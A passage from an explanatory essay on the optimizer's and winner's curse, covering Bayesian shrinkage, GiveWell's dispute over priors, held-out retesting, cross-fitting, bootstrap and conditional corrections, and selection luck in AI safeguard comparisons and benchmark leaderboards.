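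*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method, which the UK AI Security Institute developed for evaluations with a nested structure, where repeated attempts belong to questions, questions to subject areas, and subject areas to broader domains. The statistical model estimates all these levels together, so a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another. This is called partial pooling. It is the same kind of shrinkage, except that the groups can be subject areas as well as competing options.

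Luettgau and colleagues intend the method especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since running a single AI agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. The UK AI Security Institute's public software package, *HiBayES*, applies the method to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework.

The first HiBayES example measures Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates Claude's success rate at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning questions, whereas HiBayES estimates overall performance to be midway between the two domains.

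With this much data, shrinkage barely changes the results for each domain. The 95% interval for coding is 44% to 49%, practically the same as the conventional one. The conventional error bars, which Luettgau and colleagues describe as misleadingly narrow, show one standard error, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide in any case.

The choice of prior matters much more in small evaluations. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior makes it 95% likely that the spread between domains is below 0.2 in log odds, or about 5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. That example had thousands of questions, so the data easily outweighed this assumption. But if the spread were 0.1 and each domain had only 20 questions, with a success rate near 50%, the estimate for a domain would give only about 5% of the weight to its own result and the rest to the average across domains.

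Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider priors subjective, but reply that a prior makes assumptions explicit, so that others can challenge them. They recommend basing the prior on past results from similar models or tests, and simulating data from it before the analysis to see whether its predictions are plausible. For the invented safeguards, the prior with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points gives a probability of about 2% that a safeguard truly stops more than 50% of attempts. If the company would not find such a safeguard surprising, the check would not support this prior.

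Other evaluators use methods without a prior. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software tool for small evaluations, calls a Bayesian version an exciting direction for future work. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues correct top AI leaderboard scores by repeatedly resampling the test tasks, partly because empirical Bayes methods often have to assume a particular shape for the prior.

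## Objections to the Bayesian correction

The correction puts B ahead of A only because of figures that the company itself supplied: the standard errors, and a prior with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Whether anyone can supply such figures reliably is disputed, and people who compare charities have argued about it since 2011. The case for shrinkage has four premises:

1. The evaluator knows how large the errors in the estimates tend to be.
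2. The options belong to one population, and the evaluator knows its average and spread.
3. Neither the errors nor the true values have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution.
4. Once the evaluator has combined the test results with the prior, picking the winner calls for no further adjustment.

If all of them hold, the posterior mean is the right figure both for ranking the options and for forecasting what the chosen one will do.

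### Guessing the size of the error

A company can calculate the sampling error in A's trial, but calculating the transfer error requires data from live use, which a new kind of safeguard doesn't have. Titotal notes that the fields with good records of predictions and outcomes are mostly those where the errors were small anyway. A correction based on guesses also adds its own errors, which could make the estimates worse.

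If A and B both have a transfer error of 10 points on top of their sampling errors, their standard errors rise to 18 and 11 points, their posterior means become 35.2% and 36.2%, and B's lead falls from 4.4 points to 1. At 15 points they tie at 34%, and above that A leads. The uncorrected ranking returns because the difference in sampling error, the only reason to discount A more heavily, has become a small part of the total error. A transfer error of 15 points is plausible, since LlamaGuard 3's detection rate differed by 31 points between two tests.

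But a company that makes no correction is also guessing. It gives the estimate a weight of 1, as if the error were zero. If the correct weight is w and the company uses w′ instead, the average squared error of its corrected estimates rises by

(w′ − w)² × (τ² + σ²).

A wrong weight therefore beats no correction if it is closer to w than 1 is. A's correct weight is 0.31, so any weight from 0 up to 1 is an improvement. B's is 0.80, so a weight below 0.6 would be worse than no correction. The company would make that mistake if it thought B's standard error was more than about 8 points instead of 5. Provided the prior mean is right, even a crude guess at the weight improves the estimate for a badly tested safeguard, but it can worsen the estimate for a well-tested one.

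### Finding the right comparison class

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for shrinking rough estimates of charities' effects. Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for him.

Karnofsky's simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.5 scores 4.46. If the site added only one imaginary review, the scores would be 4.67 and 4.50, and the beer with three reviews would rank higher. Karnofsky found no formal justification for the number ten. He believed that the site had once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones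 when the site lowered it.

Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a charity that treats children for parasitic worms should describe other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending. Nobody had the average for any of these groups, whereas BeerAdvocate knows the average rating of its beers.

David Barry, a reader, showed in a comment how much the spread in charities' cost-effectiveness matters. He took an estimate that treating one worm disease costs about $100 per life saved and assumed it was among the best 5% of such figures. A typical charity would then spend $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

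The ranking of A and B is just as sensitive to the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, the weight on the estimate rises to 0.64 for A and 0.94 for B. Their posterior means are then 44.1% and 43.2%, so A ranks first.

However, A leads by less than a point and has only a 53% chance of being the better safeguard. If the company buys B and the wider prior was right, it loses 0.9 points on average, compared with 4.4 if it buys A and the narrower prior was right. So the company should choose A only if it is more than 83% sure of the wider prior after seeing the scores.

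The average of the comparison class matters too, especially if A works in a new way. In the table, B stays in the original class, with a posterior mean of 41.2%, while A is assigned to each of three classes in turn.

| Comparison class for A (invented) | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | A's posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier safeguards | 30% | 10 points | 36.8% |
| New methods at their first trial | 20% | 15 points | 36.0% |
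| Safeguards that work in a similar way | 45% | 10 points | 47.2% |

A beats B only in the last of these classes, so the choice depends on which class A most resembles. Doubling the prior's spread moved B's estimate by 2 points and A's by more than 7, so the prior mainly affects A. A larger trial of A would make the prior matter less.

### Heavy tails

Under the normal model, an estimate shrinks by the same proportion however extreme it is. Other distributions give very different results. According to *Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006), Dawid in 1973 and O'Hagan in 1979 gave conditions under which Bayes' rule resolves a conflict between the data and the prior by rejecting one of them. Roughly, the one with the heavier tails is rejected.

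The table uses invented figures for a company that measures safeguards by the dollar value of the harm they prevent each year. All the figures are amounts above the prior mean. The thin-tailed distribution is normal, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The heavy-tailed one is a Cauchy distribution, in which half of all values lie within $10 million of the centre but about 6% lie more than $100 million away.

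| Estimate (invented) | Corrected, both thin-tailed | Corrected, heavy-tailed errors | Corrected, heavy-tailed true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $5.0m | $4.5m | $5.5m |
| $20m | $10.0m | $7.2m | $12.8m |
| $50m | $25.0m | $4.4m | $45.6m |
| $100m | $50.0m | $2.0m | $98.0m |

The shapes of the distributions of true values and errors have little effect on the correction for an ordinary estimate, but they largely determine it for an extreme one. If extreme errors are much more common than exceptional safeguards, the company should give an estimate of $100 million almost no weight. If exceptional safeguards are much more common, it should accept the estimate almost unchanged. If both distributions have the same heavy tails, the corrected estimate is $50 million, but there is about an 85% chance that the true figure is more than $25 million away from that, because the safeguard is probably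 either ordinary or exceptional.

Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, note that people may know a lot about a prior's centre and spread but very little about its tails. They recommend heavy-tailed priors, so that applying Bayes' theorem discards a prior that turns out to be irrelevant. This is sensible protection against a bad prior, but it leaves the most extreme estimates nearly unchanged, which is risky when the company noticed a safeguard because of its high score. The proofs reviewed in O'Hagan and Pericchi's *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* also do not extend to models as complex as those in routine use.

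Karnofsky's argument goes in the opposite direction. He considers claims so rough that the standard deviation of the error is as large as the claim itself. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claim of X then has a posterior mean of

X / (X² + 1).

The corrected estimate is 0.5 for a claim of 1 but only 0.01 for a claim of 100, so the larger claim counts for less. Karnofsky uses this result against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens unimaginable harm if refused. The philosopher Toby Ord, of the group Giving What We Can, replied that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for such cases and isn't strictly right for health programmes either. Some programmes do harm, and others save as much money as they cost, so their effect per dollar has no upper limit.

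### Whether selection needs a further adjustment

A posterior mean is the same whether the company chose the safeguard in advance or because it ranked first out of ten. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994. He thought the logic was sound but the result conflicted with intuition, and he blamed the conflict on the kind of prior statisticians usually choose.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked the result by simulating groups of ten drugs. True effects had a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 4, so each estimate should get a weight of 0.2. He picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest estimate in another 500. The slope of true effect on estimate was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners.

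*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains that someone with a fixed prior already claims to know how thousands of treatments turned out, so the other nine results in the experiment add next to nothing. A wide prior doesn't avoid the problem. Although it is vague about any one treatment, it still describes the whole population of treatments with complete certainty (Senn, 2012, *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*).

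The other results do matter if the evaluator is unsure about the population. Senn (2008) supposes that the drugs belong to a class of related compounds whose average is unknown, so the other results are evidence about the class. The table adapts his worked example to hypothetical safeguards. The prior mean is 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is 7 points. The winner scored 60%, and the others averaged 40%. The columns differ in how much of the prior variance is within classes rather than between them.

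| Number tested (invented) | None within the class | Half within the class | Three quarters within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 40.1% | 50.0% | 51.9% |

If all safeguards in the class are equally good, the winner's lead is pure luck, and its posterior mean falls towards the group's average as the company tests more of them. If they differ a lot, good results from the others slightly raise the winner's posterior mean, because they are evidence that the whole class is better than expected. Allowing for the number of options can therefore raise or lower the estimate, and the company can learn little about which case applies from the scores of a single class. The correction thus depends on the prior, which Senn finds disturbing.

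In a remark that accompanied Senn's 2013 article, Dawid said that selection can make a Bayesian result enormously more sensitive to the prior. The company in the earlier example gives its estimates a weight of 0.8 when 0.5 would be right, because it thinks true values vary twice as much as they do. Its forecast for a safeguard picked at random is still right on average, but it overestimates the best of five by about 5 points, the best of ten by 6.5 and the best of 100 by 10.6.

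If a vendor repeats the trial of one safeguard until it passes, a Bayesian must adjust for selection, whatever the prior. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, credits Daniel Yekutieli (2012) with a general account of when selection changes the posterior. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, questions the conventional view stated in that title more broadly and considers an alternative posterior for data subject to selection.

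### The dispute at GiveWell

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make the adjustment with an explicit formula. He preferred to state an intuition openly, because a prior built only from what he could name and justify would leave out most of what he knew. He also gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. Amodei defended this position in a comment, writing that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations of it are usually misleading because they are too hard to do well.

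Chris Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, criticised both the formula and the intuition in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). "Wrong-way reduction" is the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple method that is even more problematic, often because it needs something people don't have, which in this case is data. Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with long records of estimates and measured results, but most charitable programmes have never been rigorously evaluated.

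He also rejected the usual substitutes for data. He argued that assigning equal probabilities treats ignorance as knowledge of a distribution, and that intuition does not help either. Anyone who can draw their prior can do the calculation. Otherwise, they are using ordinary good judgement and should not call it Bayesian. To illustrate how hazy a probability can be, he described estimating the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer within his lifetime. He began at 1 in 10,000, changed it to 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

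The Coverage Critic essay suggests using several models, surveying experts, and funding projects that produce measurable results soon, instead of applying a formula. Critics replied that these methods are still subject to the curse. If evaluators favour whatever looks good under the most models, they will favour options that several models overestimate by chance. Titotal makes a similar point about replacing calculations with gut feeling, which adds another source of error to the ranking.

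Deworming was a concrete case in the dispute. GiveWell's recommendation relied on follow-ups to a single experiment, in which treated children earned much more as adults. Chris Smith listed reasons for doubt: the children in the study had far heavier infections than is typical today (a transfer error), the randomisation was unconventional, and no measured improvement in health easily explained the extra income.

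GiveWell replied that the curse seemed to be a real threat, but that it had looked for a quantitative adjustment the year before and found nothing promising. It said it had taken other precautions by asking an adviser, David Roodman, to reassess the evidence independently, consulting sceptical researchers, and paying for studies that might prove it wrong.

GiveWell multiplies the study's effect by 0.13, mainly because the result might not replicate. If 0.13 were the weight in the shrinkage formula, with a prior mean of zero, the standard error would be 2.6 times the spread of true effects. Titotal thinks that adding a separate correction for the optimizer's curse would correct for the same good luck twice. The programmes at the top of GiveWell's list have also already had extra scrutiny, which removes some of the overestimate, and nobody knows how much is left.

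Titotal is not fully persuaded by GiveWell's defence, because GiveWell adjusts each programme separately and seems not to account for the effect of choosing among them. An essay that won a $20,000 prize found that two of GiveWell's estimates differed greatly in their uncertainty. If that difference remains after equal scrutiny, treating the two estimates alike still favours the more uncertain one. The 0.13 figure is a judgement about one study, so it can't serve as a rule for comparing all the studies.

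### Ranking threats to humanity

In June 2026 titotal applied the same reasoning to estimates of existential risk, where evidence is much thinner than for charities. In the model, a researcher estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will wipe out humanity, then ranks the threats. The true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, so a probability ten times higher is much rarer. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied or divided by an error factor, which is more than 100 for about a third of the estimates.

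Over several thousand simulations, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of about 60,000. The top threat typically seemed to have around a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, when the true chance was around one in a million. With only ten threats, the factor was about 1,000. In another version, half of the threats had errors with a standard deviation of a factor of 100, and the other half a factor of 10. The top threat from the more uncertain half typically appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top threat from the other half, but was actually only a quarter as dangerous. Titotal compares this with Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk from AI at about 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

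One commenter objected that the model's parameters explain the whole result. The true probabilities in the model mostly lie within a factor of 100 of each other, while the errors range over eight orders of magnitude. The commenter argued that real threats surely differ by more than a factor of 100, and that pooling many people's estimates would reduce the error. Titotal reran the model with more varied threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. Titotal also doubted that pooling helps much when the forecasters belong to a close-knit community and influence one another.

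The result depends on how much true risks and errors each vary, and nobody can observe either. Titotal based the size of the errors on how much forecasters disagree, which leaves out any mistake they all share. The power law comes from data on earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, which show how often small and large events of one kind occur, not how different kinds of threat compare. Titotal admits this weakness and also admits leaving out correlated errors, an omission that probably makes the curse look worse than it is. The simulations give good reason to distrust a ranking of such threats, but nobody should use the factor of 60,000 as a correction. Titotal does not conclude that people can ignore the threats, since a disaster short of extinction is still worth preventing.

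### Choosing without a prior

Ben-Haim avoids the prior by asking a different question. Instead of looking for the option with the highest expected value, the company sets the lowest result it would accept and looks for the option that could be most overestimated and still achieve it. This approach is called info-gap robustness. For a single option,

robustness = (estimate − lowest acceptable result) / s,

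where s is the scale of the option's error. A robustness of 2 means that the true value could be 2 error units below the estimate and still be acceptable.

If the company uses the standard errors for s and needs a safeguard that stops at least 30% of attempts, A's robustness is (52 − 30) / 15, or 1.5, and B's is (44 − 30) / 5, or 2.8, so B is the safer choice. At a requirement of 40%, both have a robustness of 0.8, and above that A is more robust. Ben-Haim calls this a preference reversal. It makes sense for a company that needs a result B probably can't deliver. It isn't unique to info-gap, since under the original prior A is also more likely than B to meet any requirement above about 46%.

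The method needs less information than the Bayesian correction. Ben-Haim proves that the most robust option is also the most likely to meet the requirement if the possible true values have the same shape of distribution around each estimate, with a width proportional to s. In that case the company only has to know that A's error is three times B's, not how large either is. But that ratio is hard to guess when transfer error is unknown.

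A bigger weakness is that the ranges are centred on the uncorrected estimates. With normal errors, A would seem to have a 93% chance of stopping at least 30% of attempts, compared with 79% under the original prior. Info-gap robustness can help a company avoid a top-scoring safeguard whose estimate is uncertain, but it doesn't measure how inflated that estimate is. If the company chose B this way, it would still have only the uncorrected 44% to put in its forecast.

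## Testing the winner again and other corrections without a prior

A company that doubts its prior can still get a realistic forecast for its chosen safeguard by testing it again on new cases. This is a held-out test, one whose results played no part in the choice. If new cases are too expensive, the company can reuse its existing data in ways that imitate a second test.

### Why a held-out test is unbiased

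Let k be the option that the company chose after its first test, and let V′ be the estimates from a second test with independent errors. Luck in the first test may have helped k to win, but it has no influence on the second test. So

E[V′(k) | first test] = μ(k).

This holds for any distribution of errors and any way the company made its choice, as long as the second test is unbiased and independent of the first.

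In the invented example of ten filters that each truly block 90% of harmful prompts, the winner scores about 93% on its first 200 prompts but will average 90% on new ones. Retesting takes far fewer prompts than enlarging the first test, because only the winner needs it. Testing the winner on 3,600 new prompts gives a figure with no selection bias and a standard error of half a point. Enlarging the first test until the average overestimate fell to half a point would take about 85,000 prompts across the ten filters.

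The company should not average the two scores, even though doing so would use all its data. If both tests have 200 prompts, the average keeps half of the first test's bias and is still about 1.6 points too high.

The company also has to accept the second result. Suppose it rejects any winner that scores below 92% on the second test and moves on to the next filter until one passes. The filter it buys will have a second score of at least 92%, although its true value is 90%. The second test has become part of the choice, so the company would need a third test for an unbiased figure.

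### What splitting the data costs

A company that can't run a second round of tests can split its existing cases, using one half to choose a safeguard and the other to estimate its cost-effectiveness. This makes both the choice and the estimate less precise.

Berman and colleagues give a formula for the effect on the choice. If two options truly differ by Δ and each estimate has a standard error of s, the expected regret is

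Δ × Φ(−Δ / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x. Halving the number of cases multiplies s by √2. If two safeguards truly stop 40% and 45% of attempts and each full test has a standard error of 5 points, the expected regret rises from 1.2 points to 1.5. The standard error of the winner's estimate rises from 5 points to 7.1.

The loss can be greater when there are more options. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, studied JOBSTART, a 13-site randomised trial of job training for American school dropouts. In simulations modelled on the trial, using half the data instead of all of it to choose the best site reduced the true benefit of the chosen site by over 25%.

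### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses each half of the data for both purposes:

1. Divide the test cases at random into two halves.
2. Find the option that scores highest on the first half, and record its score on the second half.
3. Find the option that scores highest on the second half, and record its score on the first half.
4. Average the two recorded scores.

Suppose one filter leads the first half with 95% and scores 89% on the second, while another leads the second half with 96% and scores 90% on the first. The cross-fitted figure is 89.5%, the average of 89% and 90%. Neither of those two scores benefits from the luck that helped the filter win the other half.

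That figure is an average for two different filters, which doesn't matter if they are equally good. The company can still choose its filter using all the data and use the cross-fitted figure only as a forecast, so its choice is no worse. But when the options differ, the forecast is slightly too low, because half the data picks the best option less often than all the data does. With the safeguards that truly stop 40% and 45%, the option chosen using all the data truly stops 43.8% on average. The uncorrected estimate averages 46.0% and the cross-fitted one 43.5%. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) describes the same downward bias in cross-validation, a related method that divides the data into several parts.

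### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates how much luck a test contains by drawing many imitation tests from the real one. Xu and colleagues use a version for options that were all tested on the same N tasks:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N, where m is smaller than N. The same task can come up more than once.
2. Rank all the options by their scores on these m tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the m tasks and subtract that same option's score on all N tasks.
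4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a test with fewer tasks contains more luck, and subtract the result from the real winner's score.

They set m to N raised to the power 0.9, which is 117 tasks out of 200. If the winners of the imitation tests scored 4 points better on average than they did on all 200 tasks, the correction would be 4 × √(117/200), or 3.1 points.

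The imitation tests draw fewer than N tasks because some of the gaps between the original scores are due to luck. In full-sized imitation tests, an option that got lucky in the real test keeps its lead too often, so the bootstrap underestimates the effect of selection. In smaller tests, options with similar scores change places more often. But if m is too small, even a clearly better option loses its lead, and the correction is too large. No general rule gives the best m. On one leaderboard that Xu and colleagues analysed, the correction was 1.1 points with an exponent of 0.9 and 1.9 points with an exponent of 0.4.

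### Conditional and hybrid intervals

Andrews and colleagues start from the fact that a winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. In the invented example, A won with 52%, and B came second with 44%. If the errors are normal and independent, the conditional method works as follows:

1. Treat the other safeguards' scores as fixed, so that A wins whenever it scores above 44%.
2. For each possible true value of A, work out the distribution of A's scores in the trials that it wins. This is a normal distribution with everything below 44% removed.
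3. Find the true value for which 52% would be the median of that distribution. This is the corrected estimate.
4. Find the true values for which 52% would be at the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

The corrected estimate for A is 37%, almost the same as the Bayesian one, although this calculation uses no prior. The corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The correction is larger when the runner-up's score is closer to A's. If the runner-up had scored only 20%, A's corrected estimate would have been 51.7%.

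The interval is much less useful. The ordinary 95% interval for A is 23% to 81%, while the conditional one runs from below zero to 79%. A safeguard that stopped nothing would almost never score above 44% in such a trial, but in the rare trials where it did, it would score above 52% about 16% of the time. The conditional calculation uses only those trials, so it can't rule out a true value of zero.

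The hybrid method limits this problem by first calculating a wide range for every safeguard. There is a 99.5% chance that every safeguard's true value falls within its range. A's range runs from about 3% to just over 100%. The company then repeats the conditional calculation, but restricts A's true value to this range. It uses slightly more extreme percentiles to keep the overall confidence level at 95%. A's estimate remains 37%, and its interval becomes 3% to 80%.

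The hybrid interval is narrower but has a weaker guarantee. If the company could repeat its trials many times, 95% of the hybrid intervals across all the repetitions would contain the winner's true value. The conditional method guarantees 95% even among only the repetitions that A wins. According to *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), a claim about drug A's efficacy needs the conditional guarantee if it is made because A won a trial. The weaker guarantee may be enough for a question about the winning treatment, whichever it is. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless someone specifically needs the conditional guarantee.

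They also applied the methods to American neighbourhoods selected for their estimated effect on children's future incomes. The table shows averages across 50 urban areas, in percentile points of adult income.

| Method | Estimated gain from the selected neighbourhoods | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

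In simulations based on these data, an empirical Bayes method with a normal prior did not fully remove the bias. Its 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. The prior was wrong because the true effects did not closely follow a normal distribution.

The correction can also show that selection alone does not explain a disappointing result. The JOBSTART programme raised participants' earnings at its San Jose site by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried to reproduce this at 12 new sites, participants earned $1,135 less than the comparison group. In simulations modelled on the original trial, the best site's estimate was too high about 85% of the time. But San Jose's actual estimate was well above those of the other sites, and the correction barely changed it. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's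 curse alone cannot explain the failure.

These intervals assume that errors are normally distributed and of known size, which Zrnic and Fithian criticize in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). They add that the hybrid interval never quite matches the ordinary one, even when the winner is obvious. For safeguards, the assumption of known size is the bigger problem, because a company that leaves out transfer error will get an interval that is too narrow.

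### Which correction works best

Berman and colleagues compared these methods by simulating experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants, running each design 20,000 times. They measured the difference between the options in standard deviations of individual results. They also tested a method of their own based on empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume normal errors and widens the interval when the options look similar. These are their main recommendations:

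| True difference | Least bias in forecasting the chosen option | Most reliable 95% interval | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Split data | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | Uncorrected |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected |

No method is best in every case. Cross-fitting works well when the options are similar. When they differ widely, there is little bias to remove, and a correction mostly adds noise. With 10 to 50 participants per option, a wide difference of 0.8 standard deviations is at least 2.5 standard errors. For two safeguards, each tested with a standard error of 5 points, the true difference would be about 13 points or more.

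The choice of correction also depends on the purpose of the estimate. At moderate differences, the bootstrap had less bias than cross-fitting for the overestimate relative to the best option, which differs from the overestimate of the chosen option by the regret. Removing the bias may also add so much variance that a company can no longer tell whether a new filter is better than its current one.

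The uncorrected method has the lowest regret because it uses all the data to choose, and the bootstrap chooses the same option. Berman and colleagues ran a simulation based on Optimizely, a commercial platform for online experiments, with up to ten options, most of which had no effect. Choosing the highest uncorrected score again gave the lowest regret, however many options there were.

However, every option in their experiments had the same number of participants, so the finding doesn't support buying A instead of B in the invented example, where A's standard error is three times as large as B's. Of the methods in this comparison, only Bayesian shrinkage lets the company allow for that difference when it chooses, and it needs a prior.

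### How much luck there is in AI leaderboards

A leaderboard for AI models resembles a company's comparison of safeguards on a shared set of prompts. Xu and colleagues applied their bootstrap to 14 benchmarks and found that the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. The correction was more than 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. It was largest on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks and smallest on a benchmark with 988 tasks.

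SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults. In a snapshot from February 2026, it had 500 tasks and 173 entries, and the two leaders were tied at 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores to 78.3%. This drop of 0.9 points is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller.

If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the top score would have been about 5 points too high. The actual correction is much smaller because most entries are clearly worse than the leaders and all the entries attempted the same tasks.

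The same imitation tests show how uncertain the ranking is. Xu and colleagues recorded each entry's rank in every imitation test and took the range that covers the middle 80% of its ranks. For both leaders, this range was 1st to 6th. They put entries in the same tier if their ranges shared a rank. The leading tier contained 13 of the 173 entries. It grew to 29 entries with 99% ranges and shrank to four when they treated tasks from the same software project as related.

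The correction was tested by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, choosing the top-scoring model on one half and scoring it again on the other. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the gap between the two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. On the 50-task test of instruction following, it left 3.2 points of a 7.8-point gap. On another benchmark, where one model was far ahead, it turned an overestimate of 0.2 points into an underestimate of 0.6.

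A half-sized test can't show a model's exact true score, so they also simulated 100 leaderboards with known true scores, similar to SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the error in the winner's score, in percentage points. The typical error is the root mean square, which includes random error as well as bias.

| Correction | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | +0.21 | 1.55 |
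| Bootstrap with all tasks | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |

Repeated splitting averages the gap between the two halves over many splits, scales it down to the full number of tasks, and subtracts it from the leader's full score. It removed nearly all the bias, but its correction varied more from one leaderboard to the next. Empirical Bayes removed the least, probably because its prior covered all 173 entries. Their abilities differ so widely that the method barely shrinks the scores of the few close rivals at the top. A company could make the same mistake by estimating its prior from both serious candidates and safeguards it would never buy.

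Xu and colleagues also give a rule for the number of tasks needed to keep the winner's average overestimate below a target ε:

N ≥ (δ / ε)²,

where δ is the current overestimate multiplied by the square root of the current number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 25, based on an overestimate of 1.12 points before they averaged the corrections for the two tied leaders.

| Target for the average overestimate | Tasks needed |
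|---|---|
| 2 points | 158 |
| 1 point | 631 |
| 0.5 points | 2,522 |
| 0.25 points | 10,086 |

The rule is approximate because it treats the leading entries as equally good and assumes that the entries and type of task stay the same. Like the leaderboard corrections, it accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it would not detect whether a developer had trained a model on the answers.

### When the error is in the model

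All these methods correct for luck in scores measured directly. They can fail when the score comes from a model that is wrong in the same way every time, as Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*.

One of their examples is easy to adapt to safeguards. Suppose a company can set a filter's strictness anywhere from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily to 100 at 0.99, then falls to zero at 1, where the filter blocks everything and users leave for an unprotected rival. The company has unlimited data from randomly chosen settings and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6, but the line keeps rising all the way to 1, so the company chooses that setting. It expects a benefit of 99.5 and gets none. Splitting the data would not reveal the problem, because a line fitted to the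 other half would be the same.

A more flexible model can also fail. Such models usually keep uncertain estimates stable by pulling them towards a default value, which creates errors where data are scarce. These errors hardly affect the model's average accuracy, but an optimiser can select exactly the cases where they make an option look better than it is.

The three researchers also simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to American cities where they are likely to find work. Earlier studies had used predictive models both to choose the assignments and to estimate the benefit, and had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of a job depended on the person and on the city, but not on the combination. Since every city had a fixed number of places, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate, yet the models estimated gains of around 60%.

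In these simulations, the researchers evaluated each assignment with the model that had produced it, or with versions retrained on resampled data. Retraining reduced the false gains for some types of model but not others. The theoretical examples, not the simulations, prove that fully separate data can also fail.

An alternative is to count only refugees who happened to have been sent to the city the new method would pick, giving more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. This is unbiased and needs no model of employment, but with 43 locations, too few refugees matched to give a precise estimate. The simulation doesn't show that the real assignment methods are useless. After seeing the critique, the team behind one of them produced new estimates in 2026 that don't rely on a model of employment, to provide stronger evidence of its gains.

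The researchers accept that existing corrections work for a finite list of options whose average results someone has measured directly. This describes a company comparing five filters by their block rates on random samples of prompts. It no longer applies once the company converts the block rates into harm prevented, as Clymer and colleagues do with their model of misuse. Any error in the model that favours one kind of safeguard over another can then determine which one the company chooses.

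Suppose ten safeguards would each prevent $1 million of harm a year, and the risk model's estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of $0.2 million. Even with unlimited test data, the winner will appear to prevent $1.31 million on average. Testing the winner again and putting the new results through the same model will give the same inflated figure.

For example, the model might count every account ban as a ten-day delay for the attacker, when attackers can buy a new account within an hour. A second red-team exercise would measure the number of bans more accurately, but the company would still multiply it by ten days. To find the mistake, it would have to ban some red-teamers and time how long they take to get back in. Catastrophic harms are too rare to count, so the company can't run a held-out test of the final figure for them and has to check the model's assumptions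 separately in this way.

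## AI safeguards and training methods chosen by benchmark score

When a safeguard does worse than its winning score, part of the drop may be selection luck, the random error that helped it to rank first. The rest is mostly transfer error. An evaluator can separate the two with three scores for the winner:

- V, the score that won the comparison
- R, its score on new cases of the same kind
- U, its score on cases closer to real use

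The total drop is then

V − U = (V − R) + (R − U),

where V − R estimates selection luck and R − U estimates transfer error.

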